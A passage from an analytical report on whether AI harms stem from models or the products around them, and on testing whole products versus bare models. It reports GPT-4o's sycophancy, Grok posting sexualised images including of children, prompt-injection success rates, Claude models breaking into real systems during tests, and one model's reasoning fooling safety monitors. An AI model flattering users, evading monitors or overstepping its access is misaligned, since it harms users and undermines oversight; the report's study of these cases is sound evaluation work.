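Paul and Nandy sorted 150 failures of products that combine a model with other components, such as document search and tools. They traced 31 (20.7%) to the step in which the model generates text and 38 to retrieval. The other 81 began in the tools, the code that coordinates the steps, or the connections between components. Some of the 31 also began with bad search results. But the study included only products with at least two interacting AI components, and 97 of the 150 failures came from open-source projects, where people mostly report bugs in the software. This selection biases the sample towards failures in the surrounding software, about as much as RealHarm's selection biases its sample towards failures in the model.

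In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 public incidents and put only four in "model drift", the one class that concerns the model itself. That class covers unannounced changes in a model's output, so it excludes errors from a model that was unreliable from the start. For example, in 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Bajaj writes that "the model behaved as models do" and classes the incident as a failure of safety and compliance, because nobody checked the citations against a legal database.

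Someone using RealHarm's categories would probably call the same brief a model flaw. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a model that answered "I know of no such cases" would have prevented the harm, and so would a legal research product that looked up every citation. A second engineer independently classified 20 of Bajaj's incidents and agreed with Bajaj on all of them. This shows that the rules are clear, but people can apply clear rules consistently and still attribute every invented fact to the wrapper.

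The largest hand-coded study is by Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. They labelled all 874 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025 and allowed more than one label for each:

| Label | Incidents | Share of the 874 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable model | 440 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 283 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 270 | 30.9% |
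| Malicious use | 242 | 27.7% |
| Problems in fine-tuning data | 66 | 7.6% |
| Poor storage or handling of data and models | 27 | 3.1% |
| Data leakage from the model | 18 | 2.1% |
| Problems in pre-training data | 4 | 0.5% |

The shares add up to about 154% because an incident can have more than one label. Three labels concern the model's behaviour: unreliability, harmful output and leakage. Together they cover between 440 incidents, if they overlap as much as possible, and 741, if they never overlap. The model was therefore at least part of the problem in 50% to 85% of the incidents, as Gao and colleagues coded them.

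That range is weak evidence about chatbots, since 43% of the incidents involved computer vision, including self-driving cars that misidentified objects. It is even weaker evidence about the software around the model. Gao and colleagues took their labels from interviews with developers about failures of the AI component, and no label covers a faulty app or a tracker, so coders couldn't count those causes.

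De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, used the same database but blamed product design. They attributed 83% of workplace incidents to a mismatch between the AI's traits and the traits workers wanted, such as when a lawyer needed a practical system but got an imaginative one. They traced 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers' choices, but they inferred those choices from a survey of 197 developers who may not have built the products involved. The study also can't divide the harm between the model and its instructions, because either could make an answer too imaginative.

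### Malicious use as a third category

An MIT tracker uses a language model to classify the incidents in the same database, which held 1,366 by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The tracker's largest category is malicious actors, ahead of failures of the AI itself, and about half of all the incidents were intentional. Most of the malicious cases involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and the most common purpose of the AI systems in the database is making deepfake videos.

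Malicious use describes the person's intention, so it doesn't show whether a different model or wrapper would have stopped them. A company that sells a video service could train its model to refuse to imitate a politician's face, or check requests before they reach the model. If a scammer runs an open model on a home computer, there is no company wrapper to change. The tracker doesn't separate these situations.

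All these studies of the AI Incident Database depend mainly on press coverage. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that only 48 of the database's 962 incidents included a public response from those involved, such as the developer. They agree with earlier critics that media reports usually lack the technical detail needed to learn why a product failed. The people classifying incidents often have to guess the cause from a journalist's description of the result.

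### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of one failure, so we can classify the case with some confidence. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In one test, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

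The cause lay mostly in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had begun to reward the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch and released the update anyway.

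OpenAI first changed the wrapper. Late on Sunday, April 27, it rewrote ChatGPT's standing instructions, which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began replacing the model itself with the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

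The flattery came mainly from the model. An earlier version in the same app flattered users less, and the new version would probably have had the problem in an ordinary chat app. The improved instructions are consistent with this, because OpenAI wrote them in response to a fault it already knew about. The wrapper contributed a little. The client's thumbs-up buttons supplied the data that skewed the training, and OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory made the flattery worse in some cases.

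### Grok's image edits on X

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs, including children, and the account posted the results. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimated that the account posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), a campaign group, estimated a total of about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including 23,000 of children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images, which included 101 sexualised images of children.

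*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to produce nudes but complied with requests to put real people in revealing clothes. A model that also refused those requests would have prevented most of the harm.

The wrapper made the images easy to produce and public by default. The Center for Countering Digital Hate dates the surge from the launch of a one-click editing feature on December 29. Conger and colleagues counted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days up to December 30 and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. The feature alone doesn't explain the increase, because it was already available on the last two days of the earlier period. Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk posted an image of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. His promotion was a third cause, separate from the model and the software.

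X first restricted the product. On January 8, 2026, it limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and on January 14 it announced that the account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Afterwards, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly did not respond to requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's own app and website had no such restriction and still generated sexual images in private. xAI had evidently not removed the ability to make these images from the model behind all these products.

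These measures sharply reduced the number of images on X but didn't end the problem. Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 images of children in the sample were still online on January 15. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still on Grok's platform. The British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*). An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December. But Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs new rules or better enforcement of existing ones.

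Both the model and the wrapper contributed to the harm in the Grok case. A stricter model would have prevented the images on X and in the app. If an app had returned each picture privately, the same model could still have produced abusive images, but the app would not have posted them under the victims' own photographs. Public posting was a large part of the harm to the people pictured.

### Counting incidents, people or severity

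The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) records 3 million images as one incident, so a count of incidents gives them the same weight as one embarrassing answer from a car dealer's chatbot.

Suppose a record contains only three cases: the GPT-4o update, the Grok images and the open database at Chat & Ask AI. Assign the first to the model, the last to the wrapper, and half of Grok to each. The model's share then depends on what one counts:

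| What one counts | GPT-4o | Grok | Chat & Ask AI | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| People possibly affected | 500 million | 3 million | 20 million | 96% |
| People affected, if 1 in 1,000 ChatGPT users got a harmful reply | 0.5 million | 3 million | 20 million | 9% |
| The same people, weighted by severity | 5 million | 300 million | 20 million | 48% |

In the second row, for example, the model's share consists of all 500 million ChatGPT users and half of the 3 million people counted from Grok's images, which is 501.5 million out of 523 million, or 96%. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave 500 million as the number of weekly users at the time, but not all of them will have used the new version. The 3 million is a count of images, so it overstates the number of people pictured.

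The rate of 1 in 1,000 in the third row and the severity weights in the fourth are invented, and other values would give other results. The weights are 1 for an exposed chat history, 10 for a harmful reply and 100 for a sexualised image. The model's share falls from 96% to 9% solely because of an assumption about how many users received a harmful reply, and no outsider can count those replies.

Of the 41 vulnerabilities that need the model, 21 (51.2%) are rated critical, the highest severity. Ma and colleagues report that this share is higher than among other flaws in language-model software, but they put the gap at 28.8 percentage points in the body of the paper and 15.5 in the abstract. The first figure implies that about 17 of the other 75 flaws are critical, and the second about 27. So 44% to 56% of the critical flaws need the model, compared with 35% of all 116. The ratings are probably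 higher because an attacker who can make a model write code often gains control of the computer that runs it.

Weighting incidents by financial loss would change RealHarm's result even more. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer in a promotional video. That one mistake would outweigh everything else in the collection and push the model's share close to 100%. But the loss fell on shareholders and doesn't measure harm to the people who used Bard.

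### The share for each type of harm

A single percentage for all AI harm would mostly reflect which cases someone chose to collect. The records support rough statements about particular types:

| Type of harm | The model's part | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False or offensive answers | A cause in most cases, perhaps three-quarters, though a filter or fact check could have stopped some | Screenshots don't show what the model received |
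| Exposure of stored chats | Close to none in the known cases | Incident databases contain few leaks |
| Attacks on language-model software | Necessary in about a third of known flaws and perhaps half of the critical ones | Databases favour flaws that a software update can fix |
| Breakdowns in products with several components | The starting point in about a fifth | Many cases come from software bug reports |
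| Fraud and sexualised deepfakes | Necessary, but the product affects how far the material spreads | Reports rarely say which safeguards were missing |

The first row limits how much of the harm can be blamed on the software around the model. Even if a company removed every tracker and secured every database, its chatbot would still give wrong answers about medicines.

To get better estimates, researchers could draw incidents at random from companies' complaint and security logs, including those that never reached the press. With 400 such cases, the margin of error on a figure like RealHarm's would be about 4 percentage points. Two coders could then apply the model swap and the wrapper swap to each case separately, with "both" and "neither" as possible answers. They could also record the number of people affected and the severity as separate measures.

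The coders would need complete logs of the kind Ezell and colleagues recommend, and they would need to know what the company changed afterwards and whether it worked. In RealHarm, 69% of the incidents led to no change in the product, so those cases offer no repair to learn from. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes AI incident analysis as still nascent and argues that comparing many incidents requires a common taxonomy and reporting system. Companies have shown little interest in volunteering the details. Since the AI Incident Database began collecting official responses in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents have received one.

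OpenAI may already have the data for a good estimate of the model's share of harm in one incident. For roughly a day in April 2025, many ChatGPT users had the sycophantic model with corrected instructions. The company could compare a random sample of replies from that day with samples from before the instructions changed and after the old model returned. The first comparison would measure how much the new instructions alone reduced sycophancy, and the second how much further replacing the model reduced it.

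## One model, several products: how test results change

OpenAI says that correcting ChatGPT's instructions reduced the harm from GPT-4o's flattery without any change to the model's weights. A test of the model alone would therefore have given both versions of the product the same score. Researchers can find out how misleading such a score can be by keeping the model the same and changing the software around it.

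### Model, scaffold and context

Vishwarupe and colleagues write the behaviour of a deployed product as a function of three things:

B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model's weights. S is the scaffold, which here includes the user interface. C is the context, meaning who the users are, what they need and who checks the results.

The two hypothetical clinical products share the same M and differ only in S, so a test of M can't tell them apart. Adding questions wouldn't help, because both products would still get the same score. The tester has to hold S and C fixed, or show that they make no difference.

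The formula doesn't give the size of the difference. If behaviour hardly depended on S and C, testing the bare model would be almost as good as testing the product.

### What 16 benchmarks leave out

Vishwarupe and colleagues first checked what existing benchmarks measure. Two trained coders read the documentation for 16 benchmarks and rated each from 0 to 2 on eight qualities that matter in use, such as whether it scores a model's clarifying questions. The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 ratings.

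None of the 16 benchmarks scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for instance by stating its assumptions. Only τ-bench got any credit for measuring the user's control over how the model works, and it got a 1. Even WildBench, which draws its tasks from more than a million real chats, grades only a single reply to each task.

The team chose both the benchmarks and the eight qualities, so the audit can't represent all evaluations. One of the 16, JudgeBench, is a control that tests models as graders. But the sample includes several of the best-known benchmarks, such as TruthfulQA and Chatbot Arena, and the gap appears in all of them.

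### One instruction, three models

The team then tested whether the missing qualities change with the scaffold. They put 15 medical, legal and technical questions to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout under four scaffolds, producing 180 transcripts. Twelve of the 15 questions left out something important. Two coders rated the transcripts without knowing which scaffold had produced them.

These are the average scores, from 0 to 2, for how well the answers to the 12 incomplete questions helped the user check them:

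| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing details first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| State confidence, assumptions and ways to check | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The last scaffold raised Claude's score to the maximum in all 12 transcripts and left GPT-4o's average unchanged. Llama did best as a plain chatbot, though the differences between its setups could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

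A company that compared the models as plain chatbots would have picked Llama. If it had then added the instructions in the last row, its product would have scored a quarter of what Claude scored with the same instructions.

A bare-model score can underestimate the deployed product's score as well as overestimate it. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that evidence from a simpler test sets an upper bound for the deployed product, but their own results contradict this, since the right scaffold raised Claude's score almost fivefold.

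All four scaffolds were system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The team did not change the memory, retrieval, tools or interface, so the study tests only a small part of the software around the model. Each average also comes from just 12 transcripts.

The conclusion that GPT-4o doesn't respond to scaffolding at all looks too strong. The paper prints a sample conversation, from outside the blinded test, in which GPT-4o with the last scaffold states its confidence, its assumptions and how to check the answer, so it can evidently follow such instructions at least sometimes. It is safer to conclude that models respond differently to the same scaffold.

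### ChatGPT's website and the API

A real product changes more than the prompt. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant when used through the API and through ChatGPT's website. They sent each question to the API without any instructions of their own. On the website, OpenAI adds its own instructions, moderation and interface.

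They used 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, which covers seven areas of safety. All were multiple-choice. The team asked each question three times by each route, with web search on and off, and collected 4,812 answers within a week. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Benchmark | API, no search | Website, no search | API, search | Website, search |
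|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

The gaps between the two routes were small, and only those on SafetyBench were statistically significant. On that test, the odds of a correct answer on the website were 0.53 times those on the API without search (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.92) and 2.15 times with search (1.29 to 3.59). The paper says the website was "roughly half as likely" to be correct without search, but this confuses odds with probability. The website was right 85.9% of the time and the API 88.5%.

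On SafetyBench, the API score is higher than the website's when search is off and lower when search is on. This reversal is more troubling than the size of the gap, because a tester couldn't estimate the website's score by subtracting a few points from the API's.

Search affected the results more than the route did. Across both benchmarks and both routes, search cut the odds of a correct answer to about a third (odds ratio 0.36). Questions about bias and safety rarely need recent information, so the search results may have mostly distracted the model.

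Some of the variation is chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. On SafetyBench without search, pairs of answers to the same question disagreed 4.3% of the time when both came from the API, 8.2% when both came from the website, and 10.3% when one came from each. Over the whole study, the odds of disagreement were about 1.5 times as high for answers from different sources as for answers from the same source.

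The API and the website differed much more in the format and sources of their answers than in accuracy. Without search, 39.1% of the API's SafetyBench replies contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% of the website's. With search on, only about 4% of the web pages cited for a question appeared in both the API's and the website's answers, so a user who wanted to check an answer would have had mostly different sources to look at.

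Encarnación and colleagues also argue that a guardrail is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. They may be right, but they saw only six refusals, all in response to questions about bias rather than dangerous requests.

The study can't identify which part of the website caused the differences. It covers one model and users who weren't logged in, so ChatGPT's memory didn't affect the results. Multiple-choice questions may also hide differences that appear in longer conversations. The paper cites work by Kirgis and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT's API and chat interface differed in sycophancy in conversations of several turns.

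### Thirty points on ARC-AGI-3

The software around the model can matter far more when the model works as an agent. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the agent must work out by playing. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to *Results* by ARC Prize, which runs the test. Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model achieved this only with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

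ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups for the previous version of the model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
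| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

In the adapted setup, the amount of reasoning hardly affects how well the model plays these games, and the runs cost less at every reasoning level. Someone who saw only the standard column would conclude that the model needs a lot of reasoning to play them.

OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but ARC Prize's runs with the later model support its explanation.

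The adapted score is probably the better guide to OpenAI's products, because ChatGPT and the company's coding agent, Codex, use both settings. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded to OpenAI that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. Both depend on software as well as the model, because some software has to show the model the game and carry out its moves.

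A model's high score can also depend largely on a scaffold built for the task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a scaffold hand-built for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game with the same scaffold, according to The Decoder. A product's high score on familiar tasks may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance on new ones.

### Claude with and without safeguards

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two products share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

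The safeguards can change which model answers. In the first pair, released in June, Fable's safeguards sent queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In those sessions, the user got an answer from the older model, which a test of the newer model would not cover.

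*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that, in the September versions, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The cybersecurity safeguards caused the loss, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cyberattacks. paddo also reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack on Fable ran on the fallback model. A safeguard against misuse may therefore have passed some attackers to a model that was easier to fool.

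Anthropic has published prompt injection results with and without safeguards. VentureBeat describes the February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

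The safeguards prevented about a quarter of the breaches in the graphical interface, while the restricted coding environment had no breaches even without them. The actions the product allowed the model to take mattered more than the safeguards. A company that read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk to an assistant that clicks through web pages.

Newer models resist these attacks better. On a test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder. Anthropic also reported that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. These tests differ too much from February's to show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the software around it.

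Ordinary instructions also affect test results. In its system card for Opus 5, a report on the model's tests, Anthropic states that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions on claude.ai, its chatbot website, than through the API without a system prompt. Anthropic found a similar improvement for Mythos 5.1, which had given undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. For Mythos 5, Anthropic largely addressed some child-safety problems by updating claude.ai's instructions and planned to fix them in training later.

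Those repairs apply only to claude.ai. A small company that uses the same model through the API has to write its own instructions and may not know which faults Anthropic's instructions compensated for. If Ana's medicine app ran on such a model, good test results from claude.ai could make the app look safer than it was.

### The same answer for different users

An answer's safety can depend on context even when the model, the scaffold and the answer stay the same. For example, "Ibuprofen is fine for a sore back" is reasonable advice for many people but dangerous for someone who takes lithium.

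*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on health and money questions. People with professional experience in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary users. Another model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without seeing a profile and once with one. Answers that averaged about 5 without a profile scored about 3 for highly vulnerable users and 5 to 6 for the least vulnerable.

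In a second experiment, the team included as many as five facts about the user in the question, but the gap didn't close completely.

The team didn't check the ratings against a large set of human judgements, and telling a model that someone is vulnerable might lower its rating regardless of the answer's content. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. For a medicine app whose users are mostly ill, a safety score for a generic user is probably too high.

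### Data exposure

These studies graded answers and actions. None measured trackers, storage or data sharing, so adding an advertising SDK to Ana's app would not change any score. The comparison of private and normal chats on chatbot websites comes closer to testing exposure while holding the model constant.

Encarnación and colleagues collected 2,406 answers through automated browsers on ChatGPT's website. They could also have recorded the browsers' traffic, which would have shown which companies received data during the same sessions.

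A change that improves a score can also increase the exposure of user data. A developer can keep a model's reasoning between requests by sending OpenAI's API the ID of the previous response, which presumably works because OpenAI's servers still hold that response. This setting, one of the two that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, may therefore leave another stored copy of the user's conversation.

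## Whether evaluations should test the whole deployed product

A test that only grades answers can't detect a new tracker in Ana's app, so evaluators have to decide whether to test the model, the product or both. They are choosing the unit of analysis, which is the thing an evaluation draws its conclusion about.

For each of the main cases, the table lists who could have prevented it and which kind of test could have found the fault beforehand:

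| Case | Who could have prevented it | Model test | Product test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat titles and prompts sent to trackers | The websites' makers | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek's prompts sent to Volcano Engine | DeepSeek | No | Only with access to the back end |
| Chat & Ask AI's open database | Codeway | No | Yes |
| Customer data stolen from Mixpanel | Mixpanel, or OpenAI by sending it less | No | The data flow, but not Mixpanel's weakness |
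| Shared chats in search results | The chatbot companies | No | Yes |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft, perhaps the model's developer | The model's weakness, but not the route out | Yes |
| Replit's deleted database | Replit, perhaps the model's developer | Perhaps | Yes |
| GPT-4o's flattery | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Grok's sexualised images | xAI and X | The images, but not the public posting | Yes |

A "yes" means that a test aimed at the fault could have found it, whether or not anyone would have thought to run one. OpenAI, for example, had no specific test for sycophancy before it released the GPT-4o update. The number of rows of each kind is weak evidence of how common that kind is, because researchers found several of these cases by looking for faults in the wrapper.

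Product tests look better here partly because they also test the model inside the product, as when someone asks Ana's app about lithium and ibuprofen. But the result applies only to that app, and if the answer is wrong, the tester can't tell whether the model or the scaffold caused the error.

### The argument for testing products

In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few safety questions can be answered without knowing where and how people will use the model. One of their examples is phishing emails, which trick people into opening something harmful. An honest worker and a thief might both write an email asking someone to open an urgent document. The model never receives the document or linked page that contains the harm, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary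 emails too.

The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think its argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They accept that studying models makes sense when people rely on wrong medical or legal advice, as Ana does when the model tells her that ibuprofen is fine. They also make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally made another for intimate images created without consent, but a reader pointed out that a model has no way to check whether the person consented. It can only prevent such images by refusing to make any nudes, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile tradeoff.

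For misuse, they want most defences to be outside the app, in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. A phisher can use a chatbot in which every part works as intended. Their argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on model tests, but it only partly supports product tests.

Safety engineers have reached a similar view from working with machines. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain that their field assesses machines where people will use them. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on the force it applies to frail residents. In a factory, the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before maintenance staff approach.

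A car industry standard allows engineers to assess a component separately from any vehicle, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult. A flat electric motor might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and an analyst who doesn't know which must cover every arrangement. That takes more work than analysing the one car the manufacturer is building, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

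Researchers still mostly measure the parts of a product rather than the whole. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of fairness, privacy and other ethical qualities from 257 papers. They found that 57.3% of the measures assess the model, 42.6% its output and 25.4% the way users interact with that output (some measures fall into more than one category). The collection ended in February 2024, so it misses recent work on agents. Rismani and colleagues treat safety as a property that emerges when a system's parts and the people around it interact, so harm can occur even if each part works as intended. The share buttons that made chats available to search engines are an example.

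Jeffrey Snover, a software engineer, imagines a much simpler product in *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (2026). It can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", so it can't say anything dangerous, however capable its model is. But the app could still send users' photographs to an advertising company, so even this product would need a test for data exposure.

### The reply that safety is sometimes a model property

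Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that safety is sometimes a model property, in the sense that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model. Other interventions belong in the system or in the setting where people use it. O'Keefe thinks choosing between them takes skill and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also write that aligning and red-teaming models is not useless. Their main concern is where to judge safety, while O'Keefe's is where to improve it, and these can be different places. For example, the harm from GPT-4o's flattery depended on who was using ChatGPT and why, but OpenAI fixed it mainly by replacing the model.

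### Too many products and versions

The most practical objection to testing whole products is that it would require too many tests. Suppose 2,000 products use the same model and each is updated twice a month, for a total of 48,000 versions a year. If a full test takes 40 hours of staff time, testing every version would take 1.92 million hours a year, the work of about 1,100 full-time testers. A thorough test of the model alone might take 2,000 hours and would only need to be done once.

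Evaluators could avoid most of this work by varying the depth of the test:

| Work | Calculation | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough test of the model | Once | 2,000 |
| Mostly automated check of every version | 48,000 × 15 minutes | 12,000 |
| Full test of the 100 riskiest products, twice a year | 200 × 40 hours | 8,000 |
| Total | | 22,000 |

That is about 13 full-time testers, or just over 1% of the original work. The numbers are invented, and 15 minutes may be too short for a chatbot that requires an account. But automated checks of phone apps have worked at this scale. Reyes and colleagues ran 5,855 children's apps for ten minutes each, or less than 1,000 hours of phone time. Testers can also replay a recorded login, as Ren and colleagues did.

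The cheaper plan could miss a serious fault in the other 1,900 products, because they would get only a quick check. The full tests should go to products that hold sensitive data or can take irreversible actions, as well as to those with the most users. Choosing by user numbers alone could miss products like the health chatbot with an open database of prompts, which had only about 5,000 installs.

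### Results that expire

A test result can become outdated with the next update, as Ren and colleagues found with phone apps. Model tests have the same problem. OpenAI, for example, replaced the model in ChatGPT twice within a few days in April 2025. But the software around a model usually changes more often, and an advertising service can change who receives data without any update to the app.

A report should therefore state how long its conclusion holds and which changes would invalidate it. Even for an evaluation of a model, the reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) wanted the safety case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

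Some updates require only a partial retest. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes that teams sharing test infrastructure reuse findings that still apply and concentrate on what differs. This would also work for products. If Ana's app gets a new advertising SDK, the maker needs to repeat the traffic test but can probably keep the results on drug interactions. If the scaffold starts dropping old messages sooner, the maker needs to retest drug interactions instead and can probably keep the traffic results. It is hard to know which results a change affects, and Lu leaves the methods for deciding this to future research.

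### What outsiders can't see

An outside tester usually can't follow data through a company's servers. Capturing network traffic is no substitute for a regulator's powers, and it took South Korea's privacy regulator to establish that DeepSeek had sent prompts to Volcano Engine.

Even collecting ordinary answers can be awkward. To test ChatGPT's website, Encarnación and colleagues ran automated browsers through rotating proxies and paused between requests. An API is much easier to test, which probably helps explain why so many evaluations test only the API.

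Outsiders can still check whether one test account can read another's chats, or plant secrets in prompts as HD Moore's team did. A company can also give an evaluator internal access. After several Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and allowed employees to share confidential information with it.

McDermid and colleagues note that conventional safety engineering also depends on seeing the design. Developers do much of the analysis, and independent scrutiny generally increases with the potential for harm. A sensible version of this approach for chatbots would require little inside access for a recipe assistant and much more for a therapy app. Until companies grant that access, a traffic test that finds no problems supports a claim about the client, not the whole product.

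### Open weights and shared dangers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can build new software around the model, and evaluators won't be able to test what a criminal builds in private. To learn what a criminal could do with the model, evaluators have to test it without the safeguards of any particular product.

When testers evaluate the model rather than the whole product, they also need to give it good tools. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, so a test with a poor scaffold can badly underestimate a model. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want testers to build stronger attack tools, such as software that combines the steps of a cyberattack, to get early warning of what attackers could do.

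Every product built on a model also shares the model's dangerous abilities. Engineers use the term "common cause failure" for a single problem, such as a flood, that makes several parts fail at about the same time. If a model readily follows instructions planted in emails, thousands of assistants built on it may all be vulnerable. Finding this weakness once in the model takes less work than finding it again in each assistant.

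But model tests can't show how much danger remains after a product adds safeguards. Suppose that a model complies with one dangerous request in ten and that a separate filter misses one in ten. If the two failures are unrelated, one request in 100 gets through:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

If a model and its filter each fail on one in ten harmful requests, and their failures are independent, one request in a hundred gets through. If the filter misses exactly the requests that fool the model, one in ten gets through. Testing the model and the filter separately would give the same two numbers in both cases, so only a test of them together would show the difference.

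Some evidence suggests that such failures can occur together. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on three of its cybersecurity incidents. The monitors would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated.

### Tests that harm outsiders

Testing a product realistically may mean connecting it to real services, whose owners haven't agreed to take part. In 2026 several evaluations damaged or interfered with other people's systems.

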